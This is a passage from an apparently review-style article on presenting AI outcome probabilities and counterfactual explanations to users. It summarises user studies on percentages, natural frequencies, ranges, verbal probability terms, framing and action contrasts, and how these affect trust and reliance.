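People can interpret a percentage from an AI system in further ways. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about confidence displays such as "85%". Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was correct. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One believed that high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer. Several switched between interpretations during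 the interview.

### Rewriting a bad statement

Suppose a system tells a patient "Knee operation: 65% success" (the figures are invented). The statement can be repaired in five steps:

1. **Say what counts as success.** "65% chance of walking without a stick."
2. **Add the time span.** "65% chance of walking without a stick six months after the operation."
3. **Name the group and count its members.** "If 100 people with your kind of injury had this operation, about 65 would be walking without a stick six months later."
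4. **Account for the others.** "About 35 would still need a stick or be unable to walk."
5. **Give the uncertainty.** "This estimate comes from 400 patients, and the true number is probably between 60 and 70."

A designer should use the "if" wording in the third step only when the calculation supports an interventional probability, because "If 100 people had this operation" implies one. "Of 100 people who had this operation, 65 could walk" describes past patients, so it suits an observed-action probability.

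The island robot's "65.6% probability of reaching the green position" is also better written as "If the robot went east from here 100 times and then moved as it usually does, it would reach the green square about 66 times." If the estimate covers only a limited number of moves, the sentence should give the limit.

Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend stating the reference class, but their survey did not test whether a forecast that states it would work better. The extra detail also makes the statement longer, and in focus groups described in the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, participants generally found concise statements easier to understand than complex ones. A designer could show the sentence from the third step together with its complement, and put the source of the estimate one click away.

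### Percentages, counts and pictures

The same estimate can take several forms:

| Format | The knee operation |
|---|---|
| Percentage | 65% |
| Natural frequency | 65 out of 100 people |
| Icon array | 100 small figures, 65 of them coloured |
| Quantile dotplot | 20 dots along a time axis, each standing for 5% of patients, with 13 dots before the six-month mark |
| Range | 60–70% |
| Words | "Likely" |

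Percentages are compact and easy to compare. Most people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred them to labels such as "high confidence" because percentages seemed more exact. The researchers then showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer to a gardening, physics or medical question. The answer came with a percentage (85% or 30%), a high or low confidence label, a list of sources, or no indicator. Percentages received the lowest trust ratings and confidence labels the highest, but the difference was small and disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right.

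Those ratings combine people who saw 85% with people who saw 30%, and low trust is a sensible reaction to 30%. It is more worrying that, across all the confidence displays, people rated high-confidence answers only slightly more accurate than low-confidence ones (3.77 versus 3.62 out of 5).

Natural frequencies make it harder to forget the reference class, because "65 out of 100" has to be followed by a noun. The Prozac story is only an anecdote, but a skin-cancer screening study by Cao and colleagues, summarised in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, offers some experimental support. Although the study dealt with uncertainty about a diagnosis rather than the result of a treatment, showing the AI model's uncertainty as a frequency helped people adjust their reliance on the model and made them less prone to favour their first opinion.

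An icon array suits yes-or-no outcomes. It shows the frequency as a picture that includes the people who do badly as well as those who do well. A quantile dotplot suits outcomes that vary in amount or time, because a user can count the dots before any deadline, such as a taxi passenger's need to arrive within 20 minutes.

The closest test of such pictures with AI output found no advantage for any of them. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) ran two online experiments, having preregistered their hypotheses and methods for both. Participants read descriptions of real people and judged their income, credit risk or whether they would pass a school course. Each participant made 40 choices between two answers and learned the correct answer after each choice.

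In the first experiment, 445 people worked without AI, with the AI's prediction, or with the prediction and its probability. The prediction improved accuracy considerably. The probability improved it slightly more, but this result was only just significant (*p* = .049). People's confidence also matched their accuracy better when they saw the probability. Few of them beat the AI: 7 out of 148 people with the probability and 2 out of 150 without it.

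The second experiment tested four displays on 600 people, who saw either a single probability or a spread of probabilities, shown as either a needle or a dotplot. Neither the amount of information (*p* = .60) nor the type of picture (*p* = .69) significantly affected accuracy, although Marusich and colleagues had predicted that the spread would help, especially as a dotplot.

These conditions were favourable, because the researchers used the correct answers to make sure the probabilities were good, and a working system does not have those answers. They obtained the probabilities by running the AI on 100 slightly altered copies of each case. The experiments are still closer to outcome-probability explanations than most, because a student's chance of passing is an outcome probability. However, it is a state-only probability, and participants were predicting what would happen rather than choosing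 what to do.

### Ranges and the people who have to plan with them

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Missing Pieces*, studied people with their own money at stake. They gave 51 gig drivers, who use their own vehicles to carry passengers or deliveries for companies such as Uber, a tool that recommended working hours and estimated the earnings. The drivers were to use it on seven days within a two-week period. Each saw one of four versions:

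| Version | What the driver saw | Initial trust (1–5) | Daily reliance (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Average earnings for the week and each hour | 3.34 | 0.32 |
| Daily | Average earnings for each day and hour | 3.63 | 0.60 |
| Ranges | Average, pessimistic and optimistic earnings for the week and each hour | 4.18 | 0.50 |
| Hedged ranges | The same ranges with more cautious wording | 3.37 | 0.59 |

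The reliance scores are adjusted for how earnings turned out. A driver counted as relying on the tool if they planned to use it at least as much the next day and then completed that day's survey.

Ranges raised initial trust compared with the basic version (*p* = .028), although Chen and colleagues had expected them to reduce trust by drawing attention to possible errors. Trust did not differ significantly during the week or at the end. Daily estimates and hedged ranges increased reliance without increasing trust. Only 33 drivers completed all seven days, and dropping out counted as not relying on the tool, so the reliance scores partly measure who stayed in the study.

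The cautious wording supplied a reference class by giving the average for "a driver following this schedule" instead of estimating what "you" would earn. This did not prevent every misunderstanding. One driver who saw it lost trust because the pessimistic figure seemed lower than anybody would earn. Three of the four interviewed drivers who had seen ranges said they at least sometimes paid more attention to the optimistic figure than to the average.

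Drivers were also more likely to keep relying on the tool after a day when their earnings seemed to match or exceed the estimate, even at the same level of trust. This could be a problem for any display of probabilities, because one bad day is weak evidence that a range is wrong. The study is more relevant than most because the drivers saw the likely result of an action. But the tool showed amounts of money, not probabilities, and based its estimates on the past earnings of drivers who had chosen to work those hours.

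Ranges worked less well for hospital staff. In the nurse-scheduling study, 12 ward managers or their assistants and four nurses used a tool that forecast care needs and staff absences. A line showed the forecast, and a shaded band showed the range in which the true value should fall 95% of the time. The researchers asked participants on which days the forecast was most or least uncertain. A wider band meant more uncertainty, but many participants looked at how high the band was on the chart and chose a day because it peaked there.

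The researchers scored answers from 0 to 1, penalizing both missed days and wrongly chosen ones. Participants scored 0.94 on finding the days that needed action, but only 0.38 and 0.31 on the two questions about uncertainty. A note behind an information button explained that a wider band meant a less certain forecast, but people made the same mistake even after reading it. Both versions with a band included the note, so the study can't show whether it helped.

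The band also made people less confident in their decisions. Their confidence was 3.94 out of 7 with the band and 5.00 without it. Lower confidence would be useful if it applied specifically to doubtful forecasts, but most people could not tell which forecasts those were. With an added chart of past forecasts and actual results, confidence was 4.44, which was not significantly different from either of the other versions.

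Some participants understood the band but did not know what to do with it. One of the few practical suggestions was to plan extra staff for days when absences were hard to predict. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* recommends colour-coded risk categories or written warnings instead of static bands. For an outcome probability, a warning could state the consequence directly: "The data are too limited to show which route is safer."

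### What "likely" means to people and to language models

Describing a probability in words avoids false precision, but people disagree about what the words mean. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, one person may consistently use "likely" for anything above 50% while another uses it for anything above 75%. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66%. *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict* describes a survey in 24 countries in which laypeople read the panel's probability words as closer to 50% than the panel intended.

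Experts also disagree about what "likely" means. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports that 10 out of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took it to mean 50% or less, and one put it at 8 slopes in 100. This is possibly because even a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche is alarmingly high. The word may therefore express both how probable the danger is and how seriously to take it, and a reader cannot separate the two.

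Chatbots often express probabilities in words such as "possible". Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 language models to assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of 11 expressions, and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people did, and gave similar numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap was for "possible", at about 51 for models and 37 for people. Some people place this word near zero and others near 50.

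For most of the other expressions, the models gave higher numbers than people did. So if a model writes that side effects are "unlikely", a patient may imagine a lower risk than the model's own number for the word. The gap seemed about 2 points larger for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones, but the evidence for that difference was weak.

The researchers also tested whether each model converted between numbers and words consistently. They gave it a number, asked for a matching word, and later asked it to turn the word back into a number. GPT-5.5 missed the original number by 4.5 points on average. Four small models missed by more than 26 points, which is worse than the average error of about 25 from always answering "50". A system that passes probabilities between models as words could therefore lose most of the information.

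Petridis and colleagues tested the words without context, and the human averages come from studies done long before people used chatbots. Context probably matters, because in earlier work they cite, models gave the same word a higher number when it was attached to a statement the models rated as true. The simplest solution is to print the number next to the word, as in "unlikely (about 15%)".

### Probabilities or written explanations?

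A designer with limited space may have to choose between showing probabilities and explaining the advice in sentences. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, by Ruth Cohen and colleagues, compares the two. All participants were university students in science and technology, and they earned money for each correct answer.

The first experiment separated the effect of the AI's answer from that of its explanation. Its 27 participants had to find the missing panel in visual patterns. They were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. The explanation was either text from a language model or a heatmap of the image areas that had influenced the AI. Seeing the explanation raised participants' confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 without making them more accurate.

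In the second experiment, 100 other people solved ten puzzles each, in five groups of 20. One group had no AI. The other four saw the AI's answer, either alone or with a language model's explanation, a heatmap, or the AI's probability for each of the eight possible answers. The third experiment gave ten logic questions from the American law-school admission test to 80 people, in four groups of 20. In both experiments, the researchers chose questions so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four.

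"Agreement" in the table is how often people chose the AI's answer when it was right. "Recovery" is how often they found the correct answer when the AI was wrong.

| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Agreement | Recovery | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Visual puzzles | Language-model explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Law-school questions | Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
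| Law-school questions | Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Law-school questions | Expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Law-school questions | Language-model explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

On the visual puzzles, people recovered most often when shown probabilities. With 20 people per group and four wrong answers per person, that works out to 30 recoveries out of 80, compared with 13 out of 80 for language-model explanations. But the differences in recovery among the four AI groups were not quite significant (*p* = .055), and their overall accuracy did not differ significantly. All four groups were much more accurate than people without AI, who were right 24.6% of the time.

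The two groups also saw different puzzles and different AI systems. The probabilities came from DCNet, a neural network trained on this kind of puzzle, while the explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and accompanied that model's own answers. Some of the difference in recovery may therefore be due to how easy the errors were to spot.

On the law-school questions, people were clearly more accurate with language-model explanations (72.5%) than with probabilities (47.0%). The explanations were also the only display that helped people do better than the AI's own 60%. With probabilities, people did no better than when they saw only the AI's answer.

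The quality of the probabilities may explain much of this. DCNet often spread its probability over several answers, which could alert people to a doubtful case. For the law-school questions, Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 to state its confidence in each answer, and it often gave very high figures for wrong ones. Nobody calibrated either set of numbers, and no wording or display can make an overconfident number useful. The written explanations at least gave readers an argument they could check for mistakes, although people still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

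Even the more useful puzzle probabilities did not help people as much as they could have. The researchers calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5% instead of 60.5% if the AI's answer had counted whenever its top two probabilities were more than 10 points apart, and the participant's answer had counted otherwise. This calculation reuses the same 20 people's answers, so it is an illustration rather than a separate result. People might do better if the display showed when the leading options were nearly tied.

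All of these probabilities are confidence scores, so the experiments can't show whether "this route has a 70% chance of success" would help someone more than a written reason for taking the route.

### Ninety survive, ten die

"90% of patients survive" and "10% of patients die" describe the same result, but they can lead to different choices. Psychologists call the first a gain frame and the second a loss frame. In a 1982 experiment, Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery offered better long-term survival, but 10 out of 100 patients died during or soon after the operation, while nobody died during radiation treatment. Of the people who saw the figures as survival rates, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% of those who saw the same figures as death rates.

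One reason may be that the same difference looks larger in the mortality frame than in the survival frame. Going from 90% to 100% survival sounds like a modest improvement, whereas going from a 10% risk of death to none sounds like removing the danger. The experiment compared two actions by their outcomes, which is close to an action contrast, but it did not involve AI.

Probability words have a similar problem. In the human averages that Petridis and colleagues used, the probabilities for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85% instead of 100%, so "success is likely" implies a chance of success about 15 points lower than "failure is unlikely" does. For the language models, the gap was only about 4 points.

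Showing only one frame, such as survival or death, influences users' choices, even if the system's designer chose it without thinking. Showing both avoids favouring either: "Out of 100 people like you who have this operation, 90 survive the first month and 10 die." An icon array can show both figures in a picture. A system that compares two options should give both figures for each, since "90% survive with surgery, 5% die with radiation" makes the reader convert one figure before comparing them.

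A display that gives the chance of success also has to describe what happens in the remaining cases. If a taxi has a 65% chance of delivering its passenger within ten minutes, the other 35% may include trips that arrive a minute late as well as trips that end with an empty tank. Wording this as "65% arrive on time, 30% arrive late and 5% run out of fuel", rather than "35% fail", lets a passenger decide how much each result matters.

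## Stating the probability as a contrast between options

Once a designer has a sound figure for each option, they must decide whether to show one figure or two side by side. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) reviewed more than 250 publications from philosophy and psychology on how people explain things to each other. One of his four main findings, that "probabilities probably don't matter", is an objection to both forms.

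### Miller's objection and a reply

Miller accepts that an explanation should be likely to be true, but he claims that people find a statistical relationship unsatisfying as an explanation unless a cause comes with it. He gives the example of a student who asks a teacher why they got only 50% in an exam. The student won't be satisfied to hear that most students scored around 50%. It would be better to explain why most students did badly, and better still to explain what went wrong in this student's own paper.

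Another of his examples, from Josephson and Josephson, is a bag of red balls. "All the balls in the bag are red" is a poor answer to "Why is this ball red?", because the real reason is that somebody painted it. The same fact is a good answer to "Why did a red ball come out of the bag?", because filling a bag with red balls causes people to draw red ones.

Much of the experimental evidence Miller cites near these examples is about whether people prefer the more probable of two explanations. Lombrozo, for instance, found that people tended to explain a patient's symptoms by one disease even when a combination of diseases was more likely, although less so once they knew how common each disease was. This doesn't show how people react to an explanation that contains a probability, for which Miller relies mainly on the exam and red-ball examples.

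The reply to Miller is that an outcome probability can describe a cause. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) summarises an old philosophical account in which one event causes another if and only if it makes the other more likely. By that standard, the statement "going south has a 73.6% chance of reaching the green square, going east has 0%" names a cause, because choosing south over east raises the chance of reaching the square.

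The account fails when there is a confounder. In the invented hospital, treatment would count as a cause of death based on the raw survival rates (58% with treatment, 70% without), although it saved lives. Interventional probabilities give the right answer, so the reply works only for action contrasts that use them. Such contrasts also fit another of Miller's main findings, that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. A standalone "65.6%" is no more useful to them than the exam average is to the student.

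Part of the objection still holds, because the contrast shows that a choice makes a difference without showing why. In one scenario from Cruz and colleagues, a robot is one move away from a table, and the answer gives a 0% chance of reaching it by moving right and a 100% chance by moving straight. A slightly longer answer could include the cause: "Moving right would take the robot off the floor (0%), while moving straight takes it to the table (100%)."

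The cause of an outcome may also differ from the reason for the advice. "Why would south work?" and "Why did the robot choose south?" are separate questions. A learning agent usually picks the action with the highest Q-value, which may not be the action most likely to succeed. If it took a quicker but riskier route, the accurate explanation is that it traded some safety for time. Designers should write "because" before a probability only if the agent based its choice on that probability.

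### The robot survey

The most direct evidence about action contrasts comes from the 2022 survey that included the island robot. Cruz and colleagues recruited 228 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They excluded the fastest fifth, who had finished in under five minutes, leaving 183.

Each participant rated the usefulness of eight robot answers on a scale from 0 to 10. The answers came from four scenarios: the island, a simulated floor with several rooms, a simulated arm that sorts coloured objects, and a real Nao (a small humanoid robot) on a copy of the simulated floor. In each scenario, one answer was standalone and addressed a question such as "Why did you move right?", and the other was an action contrast and addressed a question such as "Why did you not move right?". Participants saw each answer with either probabilities of success or Q-values, chosen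 at random.

The researchers then compared people who rated their machine learning expertise at 0 to 2 out of 10 with those who rated it at 8 to 10.

| Average usefulness | 84 non-experts | 22 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Q-values, standalone | 1.38 | 7.41 |
| Q-values, contrast | 2.50 | 7.26 |
| Q-values, both forms | 1.94 | 7.33 |
| Probabilities, standalone | 7.25 | 8.58 |
| Probabilities, contrast | 7.88 | 8.15 |
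| Probabilities, both forms | 7.56 | 8.36 |

Non-experts' preference for probabilities over Q-values is too large to be explained by chance. Their preference for contrasts is much weaker, at 0.63 points, and experts rated contrasts 0.43 points lower than the alternative. Both differences in the ratings of contrasts are uncertain. Calculated roughly from the published averages and standard deviations, they are about 2 and 1.7 standard errors, but this treats every rating as independent. Each person gave several ratings, so neither difference is firmly established.

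Cruz and colleagues did not test these gaps, only whether the average score for each answer differed from 5, the midpoint of the scale. Every average did, which shows that people were not rating at random, but it doesn't show that they preferred one form to the other.

The two forms were also used in different situations. On the simulated floor, the standalone answer gave an 89.7% chance for a move from the starting room, while the contrast gave 0% and 100% for two moves next to the table. People may have found the contrast more useful because the choice there was more obvious. Nobody compared the two forms for the same move. Each form also answered a matching kind of question, so the survey can't show whether someone who asks only "Why did you move right?" would want to hear about left.

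The results also varied between scenarios. Among all 183 participants, the test statistic for the comparison with the midpoint was higher for the probability contrast than for the standalone answer in three scenarios, but lower in the robot arm scenario (4.8 versus 9.5).

Contrasts raised non-experts' ratings of Q-values by 1.12 points, more than they raised ratings of probabilities. Most people can't interpret a Q-value of −0.411 on its own, but a second Q-value shows them which action scored higher. Some of the benefit may therefore come from simply having another number for comparison.

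Participants viewed pictures and videos and never had to act on an explanation. Cruz and colleagues did not measure trust or test understanding, and left both for later work. No one appears to have replicated the survey.

### Which alternative to name

The answers in the survey support contrasts better than the ratings do, because the robots gave the same figure as a reason both for and against moving right. The simulated robot moved right from the starting room and answered that moving right had an 89.7% chance of reaching the table. The real robot moved left from the same room and answered that moving right had an 89.7% chance, while moving left had a 95.8% chance.

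The robot arm shows what a standalone answer can hide. Its answers contain three probabilities of success from the same starting position:

| Action | Chance of sorting the objects |
|---|---|
| Grab an object | 60.8% |
| Move right | 55.1% |
| Move left | 38.4% |

In one scene the arm moves right, and the standalone explanation states that this has a 55.1% chance of success but omits the better option. A contrast could omit it too. "Moving right has a 55.1% chance, moving left has 38.4%" is accurate but makes an inferior choice look good. A fair contrast has to include the strongest alternative, and when there are only a few options, a display can list them all.

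The alternative also affects what people regard as a cause. *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022) describes earlier research about a runner who takes a painkiller, suffers fatigue as a side effect and loses a race. People blame the painkiller more if they know of another one without side effects than if the other one would have caused side effects too. Similarly, a patient may judge an operation more favourably when comparing it with a worse treatment than with a better one.

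A user who asks "Why not east?" has already named the alternative, but if nobody asks, the designer has to choose one. For COViz, Amitai and colleagues chose the agent's second-best action because they assumed it was the most likely alternative and often the most informative one for non-experts. However, COViz ranks actions by the agent's Q-values, so the second-best action may not have the second-highest chance of success.

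### Explaining a confidence score with a contrast

*Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2023) combined a percentage with a contrast between inputs. Miller had also written the objection to probabilities. The method aims to answer questions such as "Why is the model 70% confident instead of 40%?" by finding a similar case in which the model would make the same prediction with a different level of confidence. The paper is therefore only indirect evidence about outcome probabilities.

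If *x* is the original case, *x′* the altered one, *U* the model's confidence and *T* a threshold the user picks, the program searches for the *x′* that minimises

‖*x* − *x′*‖ + |*U*(*x′*) − *T*|

The first term measures how much the facts have changed, giving less weight to changes in features that vary widely between people. The second term measures how far the new confidence is from the threshold. The new confidence must be on the opposite side of the threshold from the original, and the predicted category must stay the same.

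In the main example, the model predicts that a 63-year-old service worker earns less than $50,000 a year, with a confidence score of 57.8% and a threshold of 45%. The score would fall to 30.1% if the person were a manager and to 42.1% if they worked in a skilled specialty. In both cases the model would still predict an income below $50,000.

Le and colleagues define confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the two categories, so a score of 57.8% means the model gives the lower income a probability of 78.9% and the higher one 21.1%. Readers could easily mistake 57.8% for the chance that the prediction is right, and so think the model is much less certain than it is.

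The search also assumes that users want the smallest change. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) describes a pilot study in which 20 people chose between explanations of this general kind. They preferred the one with the smallest change in only 63.81% of cases.

Le and colleagues tested their explanations on 180 people, half with the income model and half with a model that predicts whether employees will resign. In each half, 30 people saw no explanation, 30 saw a table of altered cases like the one for the service worker, and 30 saw a chart of how confidence changed with one feature. In each of ten questions, participants chose which of three people the model would be most confident about, or said that they did not have enough information. They earned one point for a correct answer and lost two for a wrong one.

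Both kinds of explanation improved scores and self-reported trust with both models (*p* < .005). People's understanding of the model did not differ significantly between charts and tables. People who saw charts reported more trust and satisfaction than people who saw tables, but only with the income model.

The gain in understanding was to be expected, because the table could contain the answer to the question. For example, the table might show that the model is most confident about service workers, and the question might then be whether the model is most confident about a service worker, a manager or a skilled specialist. People without an explanation could do little more than guess. The result shows that people can read the explanations, but not whether they make better decisions with them, which Le and colleagues left to later studies.

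The participants' mistakes are more useful to a designer. The researchers sorted 1,112 written comments by the reasoning behind each answer:

- **False trends.** The resignation model used numbers for categories such as job level, and many people assumed that confidence rose or fell steadily with the number. This accounted for 39 of 41 wrong answers about categories with tables and 21 of 27 with charts. It never happened with the income model, which used names such as "manager".
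- **Small differences.** In one question, the model's confidence was 93% for managers and 91% for skilled specialists. Five people who saw tables picked the specialists.
- **Reversed trends.** Many people read a rising trend as falling or the reverse. With the income model, this accounted for 23 of 24 wrong answers about numerical features with tables and 9 of 11 with charts.
- **The nearest example.** One participant had seen that the model was most confident of a resignation at a daily pay rate of 400. Asked about rates of 200, 201 and 247, this person chose 247 as the closest, although confidence rose as pay fell.
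- **Refusal to extrapolate.** Some people who saw charts would not answer about values beyond the ends of the line. This accounted for 15 of their 27 "not enough information" answers about numerical features.

The last of these is hardly a mistake, because nobody had told the participants that the trend continued. For an action contrast, the findings suggest naming the options instead of numbering them, writing "about equally likely to succeed" when the figures are 93% and 91%, and giving the probability for every option the user might consider instead of two examples and an implied trend.

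### Showing what would have happened

COViz shows a simulated car's real path next to the path it would have taken after its second-best action, without any probabilities. Amitai and colleagues tested whether this helped people work out the preferences of three automatic drivers, each trained with different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and staying in the right-hand lane. They compared it with reward bars, a chart that splits an action's Q-value into the parts due to each kind of reward.

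The first study analysed answers from 115 people, each of whom saw one kind of explanation. In the second, 49 people saw every kind except the plain driving scenes.

| Shown with the driving scenes | Correct answers, first study | Correct answers, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% | – |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

COViz was no better than the bars, but combining them beat either one alone in both studies. The bars show the driver's goals and the video shows the results of its actions. Amitai and colleagues describe the scores for the single explanations as better than random. But the sample question asks which of two rewards the car gives more weight, and if every question had only two possible answers, guessing would be right half the time.

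In the second study, 57% of people ranked COViz first and 53% ranked the combination last, even though the combination helped most. They may have disliked it because it was tiring to use. One participant called it "too confusing".

The researchers also found that when they picked driving scenes by the gap between the Q-values of different actions, the two paths were often nearly identical, because the car returned to its original course after one forced move. The probabilities in an action contrast might then be 70% and 69%, even if a driver who stuck to the alternative plan would do much worse. Amitai and colleagues suggest forcing a whole sequence of actions instead.

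*ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) did this for failures. After a car crash in the same driving simulator, the program searches for an alternative to the last five actions that would have prevented the crash. It starts with slight variations on the real sequence, then combines and alters the most promising ones over several generations. It keeps the sequences that best balance changing few actions, keeping the changes small and recent, and being likely to work.

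The program checks each sequence in two ways, which correspond to two of the probabilities a system can report. It first replays the episode with everything else unchanged, including the other cars' behaviour, and keeps only sequences that avoid the crash. This is a strictly counterfactual question, which a simulator can answer exactly. The program then varies the other cars' behaviour and calculates how often the sequence avoids a crash, which is an interventional probability.

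ACTER found an alternative for 89% of 247 crashes, and on average the alternatives had an 85% chance of working under varied conditions. Simpler methods, which changed a single action, found alternatives for 15% to 53% of crashes, with average chances of 61% to 76%.

A second test used a simulated tomato plant that the agent had to water and harvest. ACTER found a way to save the plant in each of the 62 failures, but the published chance of success under varied weather is 0.0. Taken literally, this means the advice would have worked in the weather that actually occurred and in almost no other. An explanation such as "more water on Monday would have saved it" can therefore be true of a past failure without helping the user prevent the next one.

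Gajcin and Dusparic then recruited 60 people for a study of the car crashes. One group learned which past action to change and what the car should have done instead, while the other learned only which action to change. After ten examples, both groups had to diagnose nine new crashes without help.

| | With the alternative action | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Found the action to change | 42.59% | 42.22% |
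| Found a way to prevent the crash | 17.03% | 18.5% |

The alternatives made no significant difference to either score, but people who saw them rated the explanations as more useful, detailed and actionable, and were more confident that they understood the car. The researchers made eight such comparisons, and none would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple tests (the smallest *p* was .0085, against a limit of about .006). The evidence that people liked the alternatives is therefore modest, and there is no sign that they learned more from them. The study varied whether people saw an alternative, but not whether they saw its probability of success.

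A newer experiment, reported in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025), had a better result. Seventy people watched videos of a simulated robot failing to make coffee because somebody had moved, blocked or removed an object. All of them saw four snapshots of the attempt. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with a generated picture of the surroundings in which the robot would have taken the right action. These 37 were significantly better at identifying the cause of the failure. They also reported more trust and satisfaction and found the task less demanding.

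Several differences could explain the conflict with ACTER. Singh and colleagues tested their pictures against no explanation, whereas Gajcin and Dusparic tested a full explanation against a partial one, which is a harder test. The coffee task also suited the pictures, because participants had to say which object somebody had tampered with and the pictures showed where things should have been. Finally, the pictures are input contrasts, because they change the surroundings rather than the robot's action.

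We can't conclude much about complicated real systems from either result. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, until 2026 researchers had applied counterfactual explanations of learning agents only in simplified environments.

### "If" and "because"

The wording of a contrast may also affect whether it helps. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) pointed out that no large user study had compared counterfactual explanations with causal ones. In their comparison, people trusted a system more and were more satisfied with it when it gave counterfactual explanations, but they predicted its decisions equally well with either kind.

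Psychologists at Trinity College Dublin followed this up in 2023 with four experiments on more than 700 people. Participants saw 16 decisions by an app that judges whether somebody is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Some read counterfactual explanations, such as that a woman would have been over the limit if she had drunk more, while others read causal ones, such as that she was under the limit because she drank little. Participants rated how helpful each explanation was and then judged 16 new cases on their own. Another version presented the same numbers as technical data about chemical safety, a subject few people know anything about.

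| Experiment | People | App's decisions | Task | Rated more helpful | Closer agreement with the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 177 | Correct | Predict the app's decision | "If" | No difference |
| 2 | 173 | Correct | Decide whether to drive or handle the chemical | "If", but not significantly | "If" |
| 3a | 184 | Wrong | Predict the app's decision | No difference | No difference |
| 3b | 186 | Wrong | Decide whether to drive or handle the chemical | No difference | No difference |

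In the first experiment, as before, people preferred the "if" sentences but learned no more from them. In the second, "if" sentences led to better decisions than "because" sentences when the right answer was that it was safe to go ahead, but "because" sentences worked better when it was not safe.

Both results may arise because people learn most from whichever sentence includes the bad outcome. The danger appears in an "if" sentence about a safe case ("would have been over the limit") and in a "because" sentence about an unsafe case ("was over the limit"). If this explanation is right, it would be another reason to state the chance of failure as well as the chance of success in an action contrast, but nobody has tested that.

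People's knowledge of the subject mattered more than the wording. When the app was right, they agreed with it in 63–66% of the alcohol cases and 56–57% of the chemical ones. Guessing would give 50%. When the app was wrong about alcohol, they agreed with it in only 42–43% of cases, because they relied on what they already knew. When it was wrong about chemicals, they agreed with it in 52–53% of cases, so they had neither adopted its errors nor noticed them.

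People in these experiments were equally confident in their answers after both kinds of sentence, so Gajcin and Dusparic overstate the findings when they cite them as evidence that counterfactual explanations create false confidence. In the first experiment, people did find the counterfactual explanations more helpful. All of the explanations were input contrasts or their causal equivalents, and none included probabilities, so the findings apply to action contrasts only by analogy.

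### Taking a fact about the model for a fact about the world

An input contrast can describe a model accurately and still leave people with a false belief about things other than the model. Tešić and Hahn asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wants a higher salary. One group heard nothing about AI. A second learned that an AI system had predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom. A third also read a counterfactual explanation for each of nine factors. For example, one explanation was that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had rented a penthouse apartment.

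The researchers asked two questions about each factor. For renting a penthouse, the prediction question was whether people with one would also have higher salaries, and the causal question was whether Tom should rent one in the hope of increasing his salary. A sensible person might answer yes to the first and no to the second, because people rent penthouses when they are already rich.

Compared with the prediction alone, the explanations did not significantly change how well people thought the factors predicted salary. But they made people more willing to recommend the factors as a way to earn more (*p* < .001), although the overall effect was fairly small. Willingness increased for penthouses, expensive haircuts and office plants. It did not change significantly for an advanced degree or the choice between public and private employers, probably because most people already believed that these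 affect pay.

A second experiment, with 271 people, replicated the finding and tested a remedy. Half of the participants read a note saying that AI systems learn correlations, that a factor linked to higher salaries need not cause them, and that the explanations described only correlations. Among those who read the note, people who had seen the explanations were no more willing to recommend the factors than people who had seen only the prediction. Participants saw the note at the start and again before the questions, so a single line of small print might be less effective.

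The explanations in these experiments were invented, and each changed one factor at a time. Tešić and Hahn expect the effect on causal beliefs to be weaker for longer explanations and at least as strong for unfamiliar topics, but they did not test either prediction.

People will probably read an action contrast as causal even more readily, because it describes an action and its result. That reading is correct if the probabilities are interventional, and a warning about correlation would only make users doubt a sound comparison. The reading is wrong for observed-action probabilities, so a note adapted from Tešić and Hahn's might say: "These are the results of past patients. Doctors gave the treatment mostly to severe cases, so the figures do not show whether it works." Not presenting such figures as a contrast would be safer still, because some people will skip the note.

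## What counterfactual framing does to trust and reliance

No published experiment seems to have measured whether an action contrast makes people trust or follow an AI system more. Cruz and colleagues used action contrasts in their robot survey but asked only how useful the contrasts were. Research on trust and reliance has almost always used input contrasts, so most of it is indirect evidence about outcome probabilities.

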